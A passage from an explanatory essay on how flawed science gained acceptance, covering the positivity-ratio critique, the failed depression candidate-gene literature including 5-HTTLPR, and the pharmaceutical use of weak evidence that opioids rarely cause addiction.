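| Define the variables precisely, and show that they change smoothly over time | Three named variables, two of which could be either ratios or differences, and no series of measurements |
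| Give reasons to think that nothing outside the model affects them much | Nothing |
| Give reasons to think that chance plays almost no part | Nothing |
| Give reasons to think that their rate of change depends only on their present values | Nothing |
| Justify the particular equations and constants | Lorenz's equations and constants, with a sentence or two about each term |

They accept that Losada arguably met a small part of the first condition, but find that he met none of the others. The fourth is especially implausible for a meeting because it amounts to assuming that the participants have no memory.

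His argument for the equations themselves was brief. He had observed that two of his variables interacted and that their interaction influenced the third, so he wrote the interaction as the product XY. But he could equally have taken the square root of the sum of their squares, or combined them in countless other ways. His choices had nothing in common except that they reproduced Lorenz's equations. He also misdescribed Lorenz's r as the ratio of a fluid's buoyancy to its viscosity, and found this significant because successful teams had worked in a "buoyant" atmosphere and unsuccessful ones seemed stuck in a "viscous" one. Brown and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would let someone describe a team as "sparky" and apply the physics of electrical discharge.

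A researcher may legitimately guess the equations and then show that they fit good data, even if nobody yet understands why. Losada asserted that his model matched the recordings, but he published only simulations. In 2005 he and Fredrickson described a statistical test of the match, but that test does not appear in either earlier paper. A real comparison would probably have shown a poor fit. Losada had first defined emotional space as the ratio of positive to negative remarks, a definition the 2004 paper dropped. Under that definition, the ratio in his simulation of high-performing teams swings between about 10 and 50 within a single meeting.

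### Who noticed, and who could publish

Nick Brown learned of the ratio in 2011 in a part-time master's course in positive psychology at the University of East London. He was about 50 and had spent most of his career running computer networks for an international organisation in Strasbourg before moving to its personnel department. There he had grown tired of trainers selling dubious methods, and he took the course to find techniques backed by evidence. When a lecturer showed the butterfly plot and the figure 2.9013, he couldn't believe such a constant existed. He asked a classmate with a background in natural science, who only shrugged.

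On 30 November 2011 Brown e-mailed Alan Sokal, a physicist known for getting a deliberately nonsensical paper published in a cultural studies journal in 1996. *Physics envy in psychology* (Sokal, 2015) reproduces parts of the e-mail. Brown called himself uninitiated and "just this grad student with no qualifications or credentials", but he included two pages of detailed mathematical criticism. He did not know how to put such an argument into academic form, and doubted that a journal would publish it even if he managed to.

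Press reports emphasized the contrast. Science News' *Ratio for a good life exposed as ‘nonsense’* describes Brown as a student with "little math education beyond high school". But The Week reports that he also had a computer science degree from Cambridge. He was an outsider to psychology and had no standing as a researcher, but he was better prepared than most of the paper's readers to doubt its equations.

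Sokal agreed with the criticism, and he and Brown wrote it up with the psychologist Harris Friedman and submitted it to *American Psychologist* on 2 July 2012. Ten days later the managing editor rejected it without review because the journal expected comments within two or three months of the original article, and this one came seven years late. Sokal appealed to the editor-in-chief, arguing that fair-minded observers would conclude that the journal was willing to publish an imposture and would correct it only if someone noticed within three months. The editor granted the appeal three hours later, and the critique appeared in July 2013. No one can know whether an unknown student would have won the same appeal, but Brown's doubts about publishing alone look reasonable.

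At least two earlier criticisms had made no visible difference. In 2008 Luoma, Hämäläinen and Saarinen, who were trying to connect Losada's work with their own ideas about "systems intelligence", remarked in a largely sympathetic discussion that he had hardly explained why the Lorenz equations should describe conversations. The reasoning behind the model, they wrote, "remains unclear to the reader". The mathematician Andrés Navas was blunter in a short critique of Losada's 1999 paper, published in 2011. He wrote it in French for a mathematics website of France's national research centre, where few psychologists were likely to see it. His argument was much the same as Brown's, but Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) acknowledge in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* that they learned of it only after their own critique had appeared.

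In 2014, Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen conceded that nothing justified the equations but thought the critics had gone too far, since the 2005 paper contained "no clear mathematical errors". Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) replied with two such errors in *Positive Psychology and Romantic Scientism*. One is the mistaken belief that chaos ends near r = 48. The other is Losada's description of the emotions of medium-performing teams as settling into a repeating loop, or limit cycle, when at r = 22 the equations settle to a fixed point and stop changing. The critics agreed that the central faults are logical and conceptual, so a psychologist who had never seen a differential equation could have found them by asking where the measurements were, or why a constant from fluid physics should apply to a marriage.

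### Why an equation impresses readers

Fredrickson and Losada did not explain their mathematics in a way that most psychologists could follow. There is some evidence that readers are less cautious about a paper when they cannot follow its mathematics.

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) describes an experiment with 200 American adults, recruited online, who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times.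 Neither original abstract mentioned such effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant for the humanities and social science group, for the "other" group and for the whole sample. Participants who had read over 100 research reports favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

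Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science, expected this pattern before he ran the experiment. But he did not test whether mathematical training causes the difference between fields, and he says something else about the groups might explain it. Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and nearly nine in ten had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, so they may have read less carefully than a journal's reviewers would. The effect is also modest, at about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual scores vary) for the humanities and social science group. No direct replication seems to have appeared.

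Eriksson discusses an earlier experiment that gives some support from another subject. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the addition, but neuroscientists did not and sometimes found them less satisfying. In both experiments, the irrelevant material impressed mainly people who were poorly equipped to judge it.

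Reliance on other people probably did more to make the field accept 2.9013 than a few extra points for an equation, which would not have been enough. Fredrickson relied on Losada for the mathematics, and her readers could assume that the journal's reviewers had checked it. Each paper in the series also treated the one before it as established, much as authors had done with irrigation's share of food. Brown and colleagues suggest that too much faith in peer review, reluctance to challenge powerful people and a general lack of critical thinking may explain the long silence, but admit that they cannot tell which mattered. Sokal also wonders whether some specialists saw the problem and politely kept quiet.

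### What remains without the mathematics

*American Psychologist* invited both original authors to respond, and Losada declined. In *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, Fredrickson (2013) does not defend Losada's mathematics and writes that she has "neither the expertise nor the insight" to do so alone. She accepts that there is reason to question the model, but argues that the evidence for the benefits of higher ratios never depended on it.

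Her main evidence comes from the 2005 paper, in which two samples of students reported their emotions daily for 28 days. Among the 87 students in the first sample, those whom a questionnaire had classed as flourishing averaged 3.2 positive emotions for each negative one, and the others averaged 2.3. Among the 101 in the second, the averages were 3.4 and 2.1. She also cites research by John Gottman, who found ratios of about 5 to 1 in successful marriages and 1 to 1 in those heading for divorce, and studies in which patients' ratios rose as they recovered from depression. She now prefers the rule "higher is better, within bounds", but thinks that a tipping point still deserves testing.

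The critics had never disputed that happier people tend to do better, and their reply, *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, addresses the tipping point. If flourishing rose steadily with the ratio and had no threshold, people classed as flourishing would still have a higher average ratio than the rest, just as they would if there were a sudden jump. Sorting people into two groups discards the information needed to tell a steady rise from a jump. Fredrickson had thought it important that the two groups' averages, 2.3 and 3.2, fell on either side of 2.9, but they also fall on either side of 2.5 and 3.1.

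Brown and colleagues wanted to know how many students did not fit the threshold, but Fredrickson told them that the raw data were no longer available. They therefore estimated the spread of individual ratios from the published averages and test results, and calculated that about 36% of the students who were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9013. The same method implies that roughly 40% of the flourishing students fell below it. These estimates are rough because they assume that ratios follow a bell curve, which in the second sample would give nearly a fifth of the non-flourishing students an impossible ratio below zero. A few students with extremely high ratios could also account for much of the spread. Brown and colleagues are therefore too confident in calling it inevitable that large numbers of non-flourishing students exceeded the threshold.

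A study that Fredrickson cites in her own support is better evidence against a universal threshold. Diehl, Hay and Berg (2011) followed 239 adults for 30 days. A threshold of about 3 fitted the young adults reasonably well, but in middle and old age even the people who were languishing had ratios of 3 or more. Mental health kept improving up to the highest group average ratios, 14.8 in middle age and 26.7 in old age, both well above the supposed ceiling of 11.6346.

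Fredrickson warns against comparing such figures across studies, because the ratio depends on the questionnaire and how researchers process the answers. She and Losada had already said so in 2005. The warning is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with a universal constant given to five significant digits.

She also argues that the relationship is not a straight line. In a study of 595 Portuguese retail employees by Rego and colleagues (2012), supervisors' ratings of creativity rose with the ratio up to about 3.6 to 1 and then declined. Brown and colleagues obtained the data and found that most of the curve comes from the choice of measure. A creativity score that runs from 1 to 5 cannot keep rising with a ratio that has no upper limit. When they replaced the ratio with the share of all emotions that are positive, the relationship was almost straight, with a slight curve and no sign of a jump.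 Going from a ratio of 1 to a ratio of 3 raises that share from 50% to 75%, but going from 3 to 5 raises it only to 83%, so a steady benefit appears to fade when plotted against the ratio.

Fredrickson goes a step further and still advises people to raise their ratio. The psychologist Carol Nickerson pointed out in a 2014 comment that a theory of how one person changes over time differs from a theory of how people differ from one another. Losada's equations described change over time, while the student data compared different people, so the data could not have tested the equations even if the equations had made sense. Fredrickson can cite experiments in which randomly chosen people learned to generate positive emotions and then gained in health and relationships. Those experiments support her broader theory that positive emotions build lasting resources. She calls the ratio an offshoot that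 the theory could do without.

### Corrections and later use

Later in 2013 Fredrickson and Losada issued a correction that withdrew the modelling and the predictions based on it, but left the student data in place (*Fredrickson-Losada “positivity ratio” paper partially withdrawn*, on Retraction Watch, a website that follows corrections and withdrawals of research papers). The 2004 paper by Losada and Heaphy then received an expression of concern, which is a journal's warning to readers of possible problems in an article it has not withdrawn (Retraction Watch, *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern*). In 2019 Retraction Watch's *“I decline to respond” but “take this history to undermine”* still listed one paper as partially withdrawn and another as under an expression of concern.

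Some people who had sold the idea gave it up quickly. One consultancy had taught the ratio enthusiastically. In *Sorry… we were wrong!*, McRoberts told its clients about the critique the same week that a psychologist colleague showed it to the firm. But researchers continued to cite the 2005 paper. By mid-2015 a citation database listed 508 citations, though some of these must come from the dispute itself.

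The threshold was also still being repeated after the model behind it was withdrawn. *The Role of Adolescents’ Personal and Social Resources*, published in 2021, says that a ratio of about 3 to 1 separates a "limited cycle of languishing" from "the complex dynamics of flourishing". The wording comes from the withdrawn model, with "limit cycle" miscopied as "limited cycle". Two sentences later, the paper adds that researchers now generally question whether any specific ideal ratio exists. *From wisdom to efficacy*, a November 2025 study of university students, uses the ratio as a continuous score, without the threshold, and checks its results by subtracting negative emotions from positive ones instead of dividing.

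## Hundreds of studies of an effect that was not there: genes for depression

The positivity ratio came from one faulty derivation that few people had examined. The belief that particular genes make people prone to depression looked much safer, because hundreds of studies of it had been published and most reported positive results.

Researchers estimate from twin studies that genes account for about 37% of the differences in people's risk of depression. In the 1990s, reading DNA was expensive, so researchers had to guess which genes mattered. They chose a candidate gene, one whose known function suggested a link with depression, and checked whether some version of it was more common among patients than among healthy people.

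### From a guess to a celebrated cause

The favourite candidate was SLC6A4, the gene for the serotonin transporter. This protein returns serotonin, a chemical messenger, to the brain cells that released it, and many antidepressants work by blocking it. A stretch of DNA near the start of the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version. Cells with the short version make less of the transporter. Both versions are common, and laboratories of the time could easily tell them apart.

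hdnewsplus' *A Waste of 1,000 Research Papers* (2019), a repost of an article from The Atlantic, traces the excitement to 1996. In that year a European team compared 454 people who had mood disorders with 570 who did not, and found the less active version more often among the patients. Other teams got mixed results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues offered an explanation, based on about 850 young adults in a long-running New Zealand study. The short version made no difference by itself, but its carriers were more likely to become depressed after stressful events or childhood maltreatment. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the gene depends on the environment. By 2018 the paper had over 8,000 citations.

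The biology supported the hypothesis less clearly than it seemed to. The short version of the gene reduces the amount of the transporter, and antidepressants block the transporter, so one could just as easily have predicted that the short version would protect people from depression.

Researchers went on to study how the variant worked. Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019), a review for general readers by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, lists seven studies that linked it to activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in processing threats. Others connected it to stress hormones, insomnia, Alzheimer's disease and a tendency to feel nostalgic. Magazines wrote about "orchid genes", whose carriers supposedly do badly under stress and thrive in good conditions. Companies sold genetic tests for choosing an antidepressant, at up to $2,000 each, and one of the most popular included SLC6A4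 among its seven genes. Courts also considered candidate genes for other traits. The podcast Science Fictions links to a 2009 report that an Italian court had reduced a sentence because of the defendant's version of MAOA, known as the "warrior gene".

### What a positive result is worth

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size that exists. It rises with the number of participants. By convention, researchers call a result positive, or statistically significant, if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. So even when there is no effect, about one study in 20 will have a positive result.

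In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research, combined these quantities with the odds that an idea is true before anyone tests it:

share of positive findings that are true = (power × prior odds) / (power × prior odds + threshold)

Suppose one idea is true for every 100 that are false, power is 20% and the threshold is 0.05. The numerator is 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 and the denominator is 0.002 + 0.05 = 0.052, so only about 4% of the positive findings are true. Researchers who test 100 true ideas and 10,000 false ones would get 20 correct positives and 500 mistaken ones.

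This calculation assumes that researchers report their results honestly and in full. Ioannidis also allows for bias, meaning the share of analyses that researchers report as positive when they should have come out negative. If that share is 20%, the proportion of positive findings that are true falls to about 1.5%.

In the formula, a positive result multiplies the odds in favour of an idea by the power divided by the threshold. This factor is 16 with 80% power and 4 with 20% power. For candidate genes the factor was much lower. By 2018 large studies had found some variants that affect depression, and the strongest raised the odds of the illness by only about 4% per copy. A study needs about 34,000 people, half of them patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. In a review of 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009, the median study had 345 people.

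A study of 345 people has about a 6% chance of a positive result for that strongest variant, compared with 5% for a variant that does nothing. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that a variant has such an effect by only about 1.2, which is roughly half the weight of one person's private evidence in the cascade example. About a fifth of the positive results for the strongest variant would also point in the wrong direction. Detecting interactions usually requires even larger samples.

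### Why most published results were positive

If studies this small had reported everything they found, about one in 20 would have been positive. In the same review, 65% were.

Part of the reason is publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. The review by Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller covered research on depression, attention deficit disorder, alcohol abuse and suicidal behaviour, according to Medical Xpress (2011). Results were significant in 96% of studies that reported something new, compared with 27% of attempts to repeat an earlier finding. Journals have little reason to print a null result about an obscure gene, but a failure to confirm a famous claim is newsworthy.

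Flexible analysis also produces false positives. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses of pure noise has a 64% chance of at least one significant result, and researchers on this subject had many analyses to choose from. In 2010 defenders of the interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress published tables of 43 studies and classed 33 as positive. In 13 of these, each short copy added to the risk; in 10 others, only people with two short copies were affected; and in nine, a single copy was enough. Five of the 33 found the effect only in women or girls. These are different biological claims, but the defenders counted them all as support for the same hypothesis.

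Replication Index's *The 5-HTTLPR Debacle* (2022) looked for signs of such selection in 1,262 test results, which a computer program extracted from 181 articles with the variant's name in the title. Many results fall just on the significant side of the 0.05 threshold, and far fewer fall just on the other side. Overall, 63% were significant, compared with the 19% expected from a statistical model of their distribution. The program also collected tests that did not involve the gene, such as the effect of stress on mood, which probably makes the literature look more reliable than it was.

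A wider review of 315 papers on genes and environments, *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?*, found that between 67% and 83% of studies were positive, and that the percentage did not seem to depend on the gene studied. If the studies had been detecting real effects, some of the 34 genes should have produced positive results more often than others. About 70% of the papers also used samples that appeared in other reports, so the literature contained far fewer independent checks than papers.

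Later studies generally took the first result as given. A team that scanned people's brains tested what the variant did to the amygdala without rechecking whether it affected depression, and a positive result looked like confirmation of the original claim. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander compares this to an explorer who reports unicorns and then describes their diet and subspecies. He also noticed that specialists kept finding that the gene affected or interacted with whatever they already suspected of causing depression, such as stress hormones or bad parenting.

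Alexander calls all this "lies", but publication bias and flexible analysis can produce such a literature without anyone lying.

### A clue in the sample sizes

Duncan began to doubt these studies as a graduate student. She told Stanford that larger studies tended to find no effect while very small ones tended to find one, and concluded that publication bias was the only possible reason.

Her reasoning requires no knowledge of serotonin or the brain. A real effect is the same size regardless of sample size. Estimates from small studies should scatter widely around the true value and those from large studies should cluster close to it, so large studies should detect a real effect more often. If there is no effect and journals publish mainly positive results, the small studies that get published will be the ones that overestimated the effect. With 345 people, a variant has to appear to raise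 the odds of depression by about 35% to pass the 0.05 threshold. That is eight times the effect of the strongest variant known in 2018, so any positive result from such a study must greatly exaggerate the variant's effect.

In the defenders' own tables, the 33 positive studies had a median size of 495 people, while the ten that found no effect or the opposite effect had a median of 1,034. The two largest studies each had over 4,000 people, and neither supported the hypothesis.

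*Here's an interesting story right in your sweet spot*, a letter to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog Statistical Modeling, lists other warning signs that a reader could check without knowing any biology. They include reports of large effects from something that could only have small ones, and a long run of negative studies that people ignored. But the letter was written after the refutation, when the signs were easier to recognise.

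Duncan was a little too quick to rule out other explanations. Small studies can interview each participant at length, but large ones often rely on a short questionnaire. If the interaction were real and only careful interviews could reveal it, small studies would find it and large ones would miss it. The defenders argued this in 2010, and their tables partly support them. Of the 22 studies that used interviews or objective records of stress, 21 were positive, compared with 12 of the 21 that relied on questionnaires. The two explanations predict much the same pattern, so sample sizes could raise a strong suspicion but not settle the matter.

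### Rival summaries of the same evidence

Researchers usually try to resolve conflicts between studies with a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results statistically, but here the meta-analyses conflicted too. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* reports that Munafò, Risch and their respective colleagues found no interaction in 2009, while later analyses led by Sharpley and by Bleys found one. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a 2022 review, also cites a 2011 analysis by Karg and colleagues that found an interaction.

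| Meta-analysis | What it combined | People | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munafò, 2009 | Published results from the five studies most like the original | 2,999 | No |
| Risch, 2009 | Participants' data from earlier studies, analysed in one way | 14,250 | No |
| Karg, 2011 | Published results, selected broadly | 40,749 | Yes |
| Sharpley, 2014 | Published results, selected broadly | About 55,000 | Yes |
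| Culverhouse, 2017 | Participants' data, published or not, analysed in one way | 38,802 | No |
| Bleys, 2018 | Published results from 51 studies | 51,449 | Yes, small |

The positive analyses all drew broadly on published results. If journals are more likely to publish positive findings, pooling those results carries the bias into the total, which looks more convincing as more studies are added. Critics also objected that Karg and Sharpley combined significance levels in a way that could count a study as support even when its effect ran in the opposite direction.

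Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, tried to avoid these problems. They invited every group that had published on the question and had genotyped at least 300 people, along with others with suitable unpublished data. They published their plan before the analysis. Each group then ran the same computer script on its own data, so nobody could pick the genetic coding or subgroup that gave the strongest result.

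The 31 datasets clearly showed that women and people who had experienced stress were more prone to depression, as expected, but they showed no interaction between stress and the gene. In the analysis of childhood maltreatment, each short copy multiplied the effect of maltreatment on the odds of depression by an estimated 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21), where 1 means no interaction. This interval is compatible with a modest interaction, and the team excludes only a strong one that applies to people in general.

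Some datasets that earlier meta-analyses had counted as supporting the effect no longer supported it when analyzed with the common script. Two analyses of young adults reached the 0.05 threshold, but they included only 583 and 1,142 people, and in both, stress appeared to protect against depression.

Caspi and Moffitt had objected to the plan. They said that small studies are often the most carefully designed, and that a record of depression at any time in life does not show whether the stress came first. Culverhouse and colleagues therefore ran separate analyses of studies that had followed people over time and of cases with formal diagnoses, and neither convincingly supported the interaction. Adding estimates from the 2003 study to the analyses that could include them did not change the results. The best answer to the argument about measurement is a second New Zealand study, from Christchurch,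 which Culverhouse and colleagues also cite. It had nearly the same measures, outcomes and sample as the original and did not replicate its finding.

Some invited groups declined to take part, which is a weakness. The team thinks this mattered little because several of those groups had unsuitable data or only Asian participants, whom the main analysis excluded.

### Eighteen famous genes against random ones

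Two years later, a much larger study tested the other famous genes as well. CU Boulder's *Do 'depression genes' exist?* (2019) describes how Richard Border, Keller and colleagues examined the 18 genes that had appeared most often in depression research, each in at least ten studies, using data from about 620,000 people. Sample sizes ranged from 62,138 to 443,264, depending on the measure of depression. The team registered its analyses in advance and used a far more lenient threshold than geneticists normally do, to avoid missing any effect.

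It found no clear effect of any of the commonly studied variants, alone or in combination with childhood trauma, adult trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than randomly chosen genes. One variant, in the gene COMT, passed the lenient threshold on one measure, but this is unsurprising among more than a hundred tests. If that effect is real, detecting it reliably would take over 100,000 people.

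The psychologist Suzanne Vrshek-Schallhorn, whom hdnewsplus quotes, objected that the team had measured stress with crude yes-or-no questions, which she called "a new low". Border replied with a simulation. He and his colleagues assumed an effect just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to have an even chance of finding it, then replaced half the diagnoses and half the records of trauma with coin tosses. With a sample as large as the one in their study, they would still have detected the effect almost every time.

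The reply rules out the large effects that small studies had reported. It is less decisive against a small interaction that appears only with certain kinds of stress, because a large study with poor measures could miss it. But the measures can't have been worthless, since people who reported childhood trauma had about 66% higher odds of depression. Small studies could not have detected a small interaction either, so their positive results would not be evidence for it.

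Defenders have since proposed narrower versions of the claim that made the variant famous. *5-HTTLPR and use of antidepressants after colorectal cancer*, from 2015, suggested that the interaction might exist only at certain ages, in one sex, or for some types of stress or depression. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 22 studies, reports an interaction with chronic stress but not with acute stress. This could be true, but dividing a literature shaped by selective publication into subgroups makes chance findings more likely. Testing it would require a large new study with good interviews and a plan registered beforehand.

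### Which experts agreed

Keller denies that there was ever a consensus on candidate genes comparable to the one on evolution or global warming, because some people were sceptical from the 1990s. He is right about science as a whole, but there was agreement within parts of psychiatry and psychology. Border says he has colleagues in other sciences who never knew the genes were in question, while Keller, according to CU Boulder, says geneticists had known for years that the approach was flawed. The answer a layperson got from "the experts" would have depended on which department they asked.

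Warnings in print had little effect. Marcus Munafò was at first impressed by the early research, but noticed in his own work that better methods made a link less likely to appear. In 2005 he and others published a study that drew on about 100,000 people and found no link, but the number of papers on the gene and depression quadrupled over the next decade. In 2011 the journal Behavior Genetics tightened its rules, though researchers could still publish elsewhere. In *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, Hewitt (2011) wrote that the literature was full of reports that had failed rigorous replication, and recommended that authors correct for the number of tests they had run and disclose every analysis of the same data.

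The people who exposed the error were only partly outsiders. Duncan and Keller worked on the genetics of behaviour and understood the methods, but their own research did not depend on candidate genes. Alexander was further from the field. He did not discover the problem, and he wrote after the main test had appeared. He says he may trust geneticists on this question more than other psychiatrists do, so he still deferred to experts, but to a different group. Derringer's *Additional Readings & Sources* recommends Alexander's review to students of behaviour genetics as an excellent overview, and cautions them that he has drawn substantial criticism for other writing.

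Other outsiders drew the wrong lesson from the 2019 study. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, first reported it under a headline calling for an end to the search for the genetic basis of depression. Border and Keller had rejected 18 guesses about which genes matter, but they still held that genes affect depression and had not called for the search to end.

### What replaced the candidates

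Geneticists now use genome-wide association studies, which test millions of variants at once instead of guessing which ones matter. So many tests would produce too many false positives at the usual threshold, so a variant's p-value has to be below 0.00000005. In the formula above, with prior odds of 1 to 100 and 20% power, the stricter threshold raises the share of positive findings that are true from 4% to over 99.99%, again before accounting for bias. Studies need enormous samples to detect variants at this threshold.

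*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025) combined data on 688,808 people with major depression and 4,364,225 without. It found 697 associated variants in 635 regions of the genome. A score that adds up the effects of many variants explained at most 5.8% of the differences in risk among people of European ancestry, and less in most other groups. The score is too weak to predict who will become depressed, and any single gene is a much weaker predictor.

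Of 18,737 genes, the one with the strongest evidence of a link to depression in 2025 was an old candidate, DRD2. It codes for a dopamine receptor and was among the 18 genes that Border and his colleagues tested. They also found a signal for it, but in only one of their two main samples. Eighteen genes drawn at random would include the top one about once in a thousand draws, so the early guess about dopamine may have had some merit. This is uncertain, because another way of ranking the genes ties DRD2 with a neighbouring gene. Even if the guess was right, the early belief was unfounded, because studies of a few hundred people could not have detected the effect.

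Candidate gene papers have become rarer but still appear. According to Replication Index, the number of new articles on 5-HTTLPR and citations to old ones were both falling by 2022. A 2023 paper on patients receiving treatment for hepatitis C, *HTR1A, TPH2, and 5-HTTLPR Polymorphisms*, cites meta-analyses on both sides and treats the question as open. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 systematic review, still covers candidate genes but warns that the older studies tested implausible ideas on small samples and left researchers too many ways to analyse the data.

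## Commercial capture: the belief that opioids rarely cause addiction

Capture is control by a commercial or ideological interest over what a field studies, publishes or teaches. In American pain medicine, companies with a product to sell strongly influenced what doctors read and learned. By contrast, nobody directed the research on depression genes; journals preferred positive results, and researchers supplied them.

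Opioids are a family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone. Doctors had often hesitated to prescribe them for fear of addiction, especially for long-lasting conditions such as back pain. In the 1990s many doctors came to believe that patients in genuine pain with no history of drug abuse rarely become addicted. The American company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in 1996. By 1997 the company claimed in advertisements to doctors that fewer than 1% of patients who take opioids become addicted.

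### Five sentences and 38 patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Hershel Jick, a drug safety researcher at Boston University, and his assistant Jane Porter. They had searched their records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

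Four in 11,882 is about one in 3,000, but that is only how often hospital notes recorded a new addiction. In an article on Purdue's marketing, Egilman, Collins and colleagues point out that some of the patients may have had a single pill or injection, that hospital staff controlled every dose, and that nobody followed the patients after they went home. Porter and Jick did not report how long anyone took the drugs. If only 100 of the patients took them for long enough to be at risk, four cases would be a rate of 4%.

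Egilman has advised patients and counties in opioid lawsuits, so he is not neutral. But Jick agrees with him on the main point. Jick testified that the letter contained no information about people taking OxyContin. He told the Associated Press in a 2017 interview, carried by CBS News, that the letter has no bearing on long-term use outside the hospital.

The other much-cited paper of the decade, Portenoy and Foley's *Chronic use of opioid analgesics in non-malignant pain* (1986), did concern long-term use. It reviewed 38 patients who were taking opioids for pain not caused by cancer, half of them for four years or more. Twenty-four reported acceptable or full relief and 14 did not. Only two became difficult to manage, both with a history of drug abuse. The paper cautiously concluded that opioids can be a safe and humane option for patients with intractable pain and no history of drug abuse.

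The study had no comparison group, and two-thirds of the patients took less than the equivalent of 20 mg of morphine a day. It was also too small to show that addiction is rare. At most 36 of the patients had no history of abuse, and even if none of them became addicted, the true rate could still be as high as 8% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Purdue supported its claim of low risk with the letter, a survey of burn units by Perry and Heidrich, and a study of headache patients by Medina and Diamond. The burn-unit result comes from *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, a review of the evidence on misuse, and the other details come from Egilman and colleagues.

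| Paper | Patients | How the researchers identified addiction | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Jick | 11,882 hospital patients given at least one narcotic | Notes by doctors and nurses | 4 |
| Perry and Heidrich | About 10,000 patients having burns cleaned | Questionnaires that relied on staff members' memories | None |
| Medina and Diamond | 62 headache patients who took narcotics or barbiturate combinations at least four times a week for six months | Definitions in the standard psychiatric manual | 13 |

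The third paper, the only one of the three to look at frequent use over months, found a problem in about a fifth of such patients. Other reviews of chronic pain patients found addiction rates from about 3% to 34%, too wide a range to justify quoting a single figure. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that the three papers did not support Purdue's claim. It made the company replace the statement in OxyContin's package insert that addiction was "very rare" with "data are not available to establish the true incidence of addiction".

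### 608 citations

In 2017 Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and three colleagues in Toronto examined how later authors had used the 1980 letter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* describes the method as simple enough for an undergraduate to do in a few hours, but nobody had done it in 37 years. The team found 608 citations. In 72%, the authors used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and in 81% they did not mention that the patients it described had been in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale.

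Some authors went far beyond the letter. One wrote in 1998 that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Another, in 1994, assumed that the letter was about cancer patients. *Scientific American* called it an "extensive study" in 1990, and *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001. Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, a doctor who wanted to check the letter had to find the printed issue.

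This amplification resembles the spread of the irrigation figures, except that here somebody profited from it. It is less clear how much harm the letter itself did. According to the report that CBS News carried, Juurlink found its role difficult to overstate, because it helped manufacturers convince ordinary doctors that addiction was not a concern. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care, and treat it as an emblem of how drug companies influenced doctors. Their view is supported by WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, in which Jick recalls that the letter was almost inconsequential when it appeared and that companies began to use it only years later. The letter helped the companies' marketing, but that marketing seems to have done at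 least as much to make the letter famous.

### Shaping a field without inventing data

A company can cite honest papers to advance its own claims. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched for the titles of 15 scientific articles, including the letter and the 38-patient series, in an archive of documents that opioid companies had to release in lawsuits. They found the titles in 3,666 documents, which cite the articles to support five claims: that opioids work for chronic pain, that they are rarely addictive, that apparent addiction is often untreated pain, that no dose is too high, and that questionnaires can identify the patients at risk.

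A company first picks the few papers that suit it and trains its sales staff to cite them when a doctor worries about addiction. But the staff reach only the doctors they visit, and doctors know that the staff are there to sell. So the company also gives grants for the courses that doctors take to keep their knowledge up to date. The lecturer is usually a specialist who already favours wider use of the drug, and the course cites the same papers. *Pills and the damage done* (2024) describes all-expenses-paid seminars where pain specialists and patient charities urged doctors to overcome their "opiophobia". It also mentions a 2007 American Medical Association training course that a Purdue grant made possible.

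Specialists with company ties then help write guidelines. In 2013, for example, Lynn Webster was both president of the American Academy of Pain Medicine and a paid expert for the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, and he wrote treatment guidelines that promoted screening questionnaires. He had co-authored one of the 15 articles, which introduced such a questionnaire. Eventually people with no ties to the industry repeat the claim because they find it in guidelines and textbooks.

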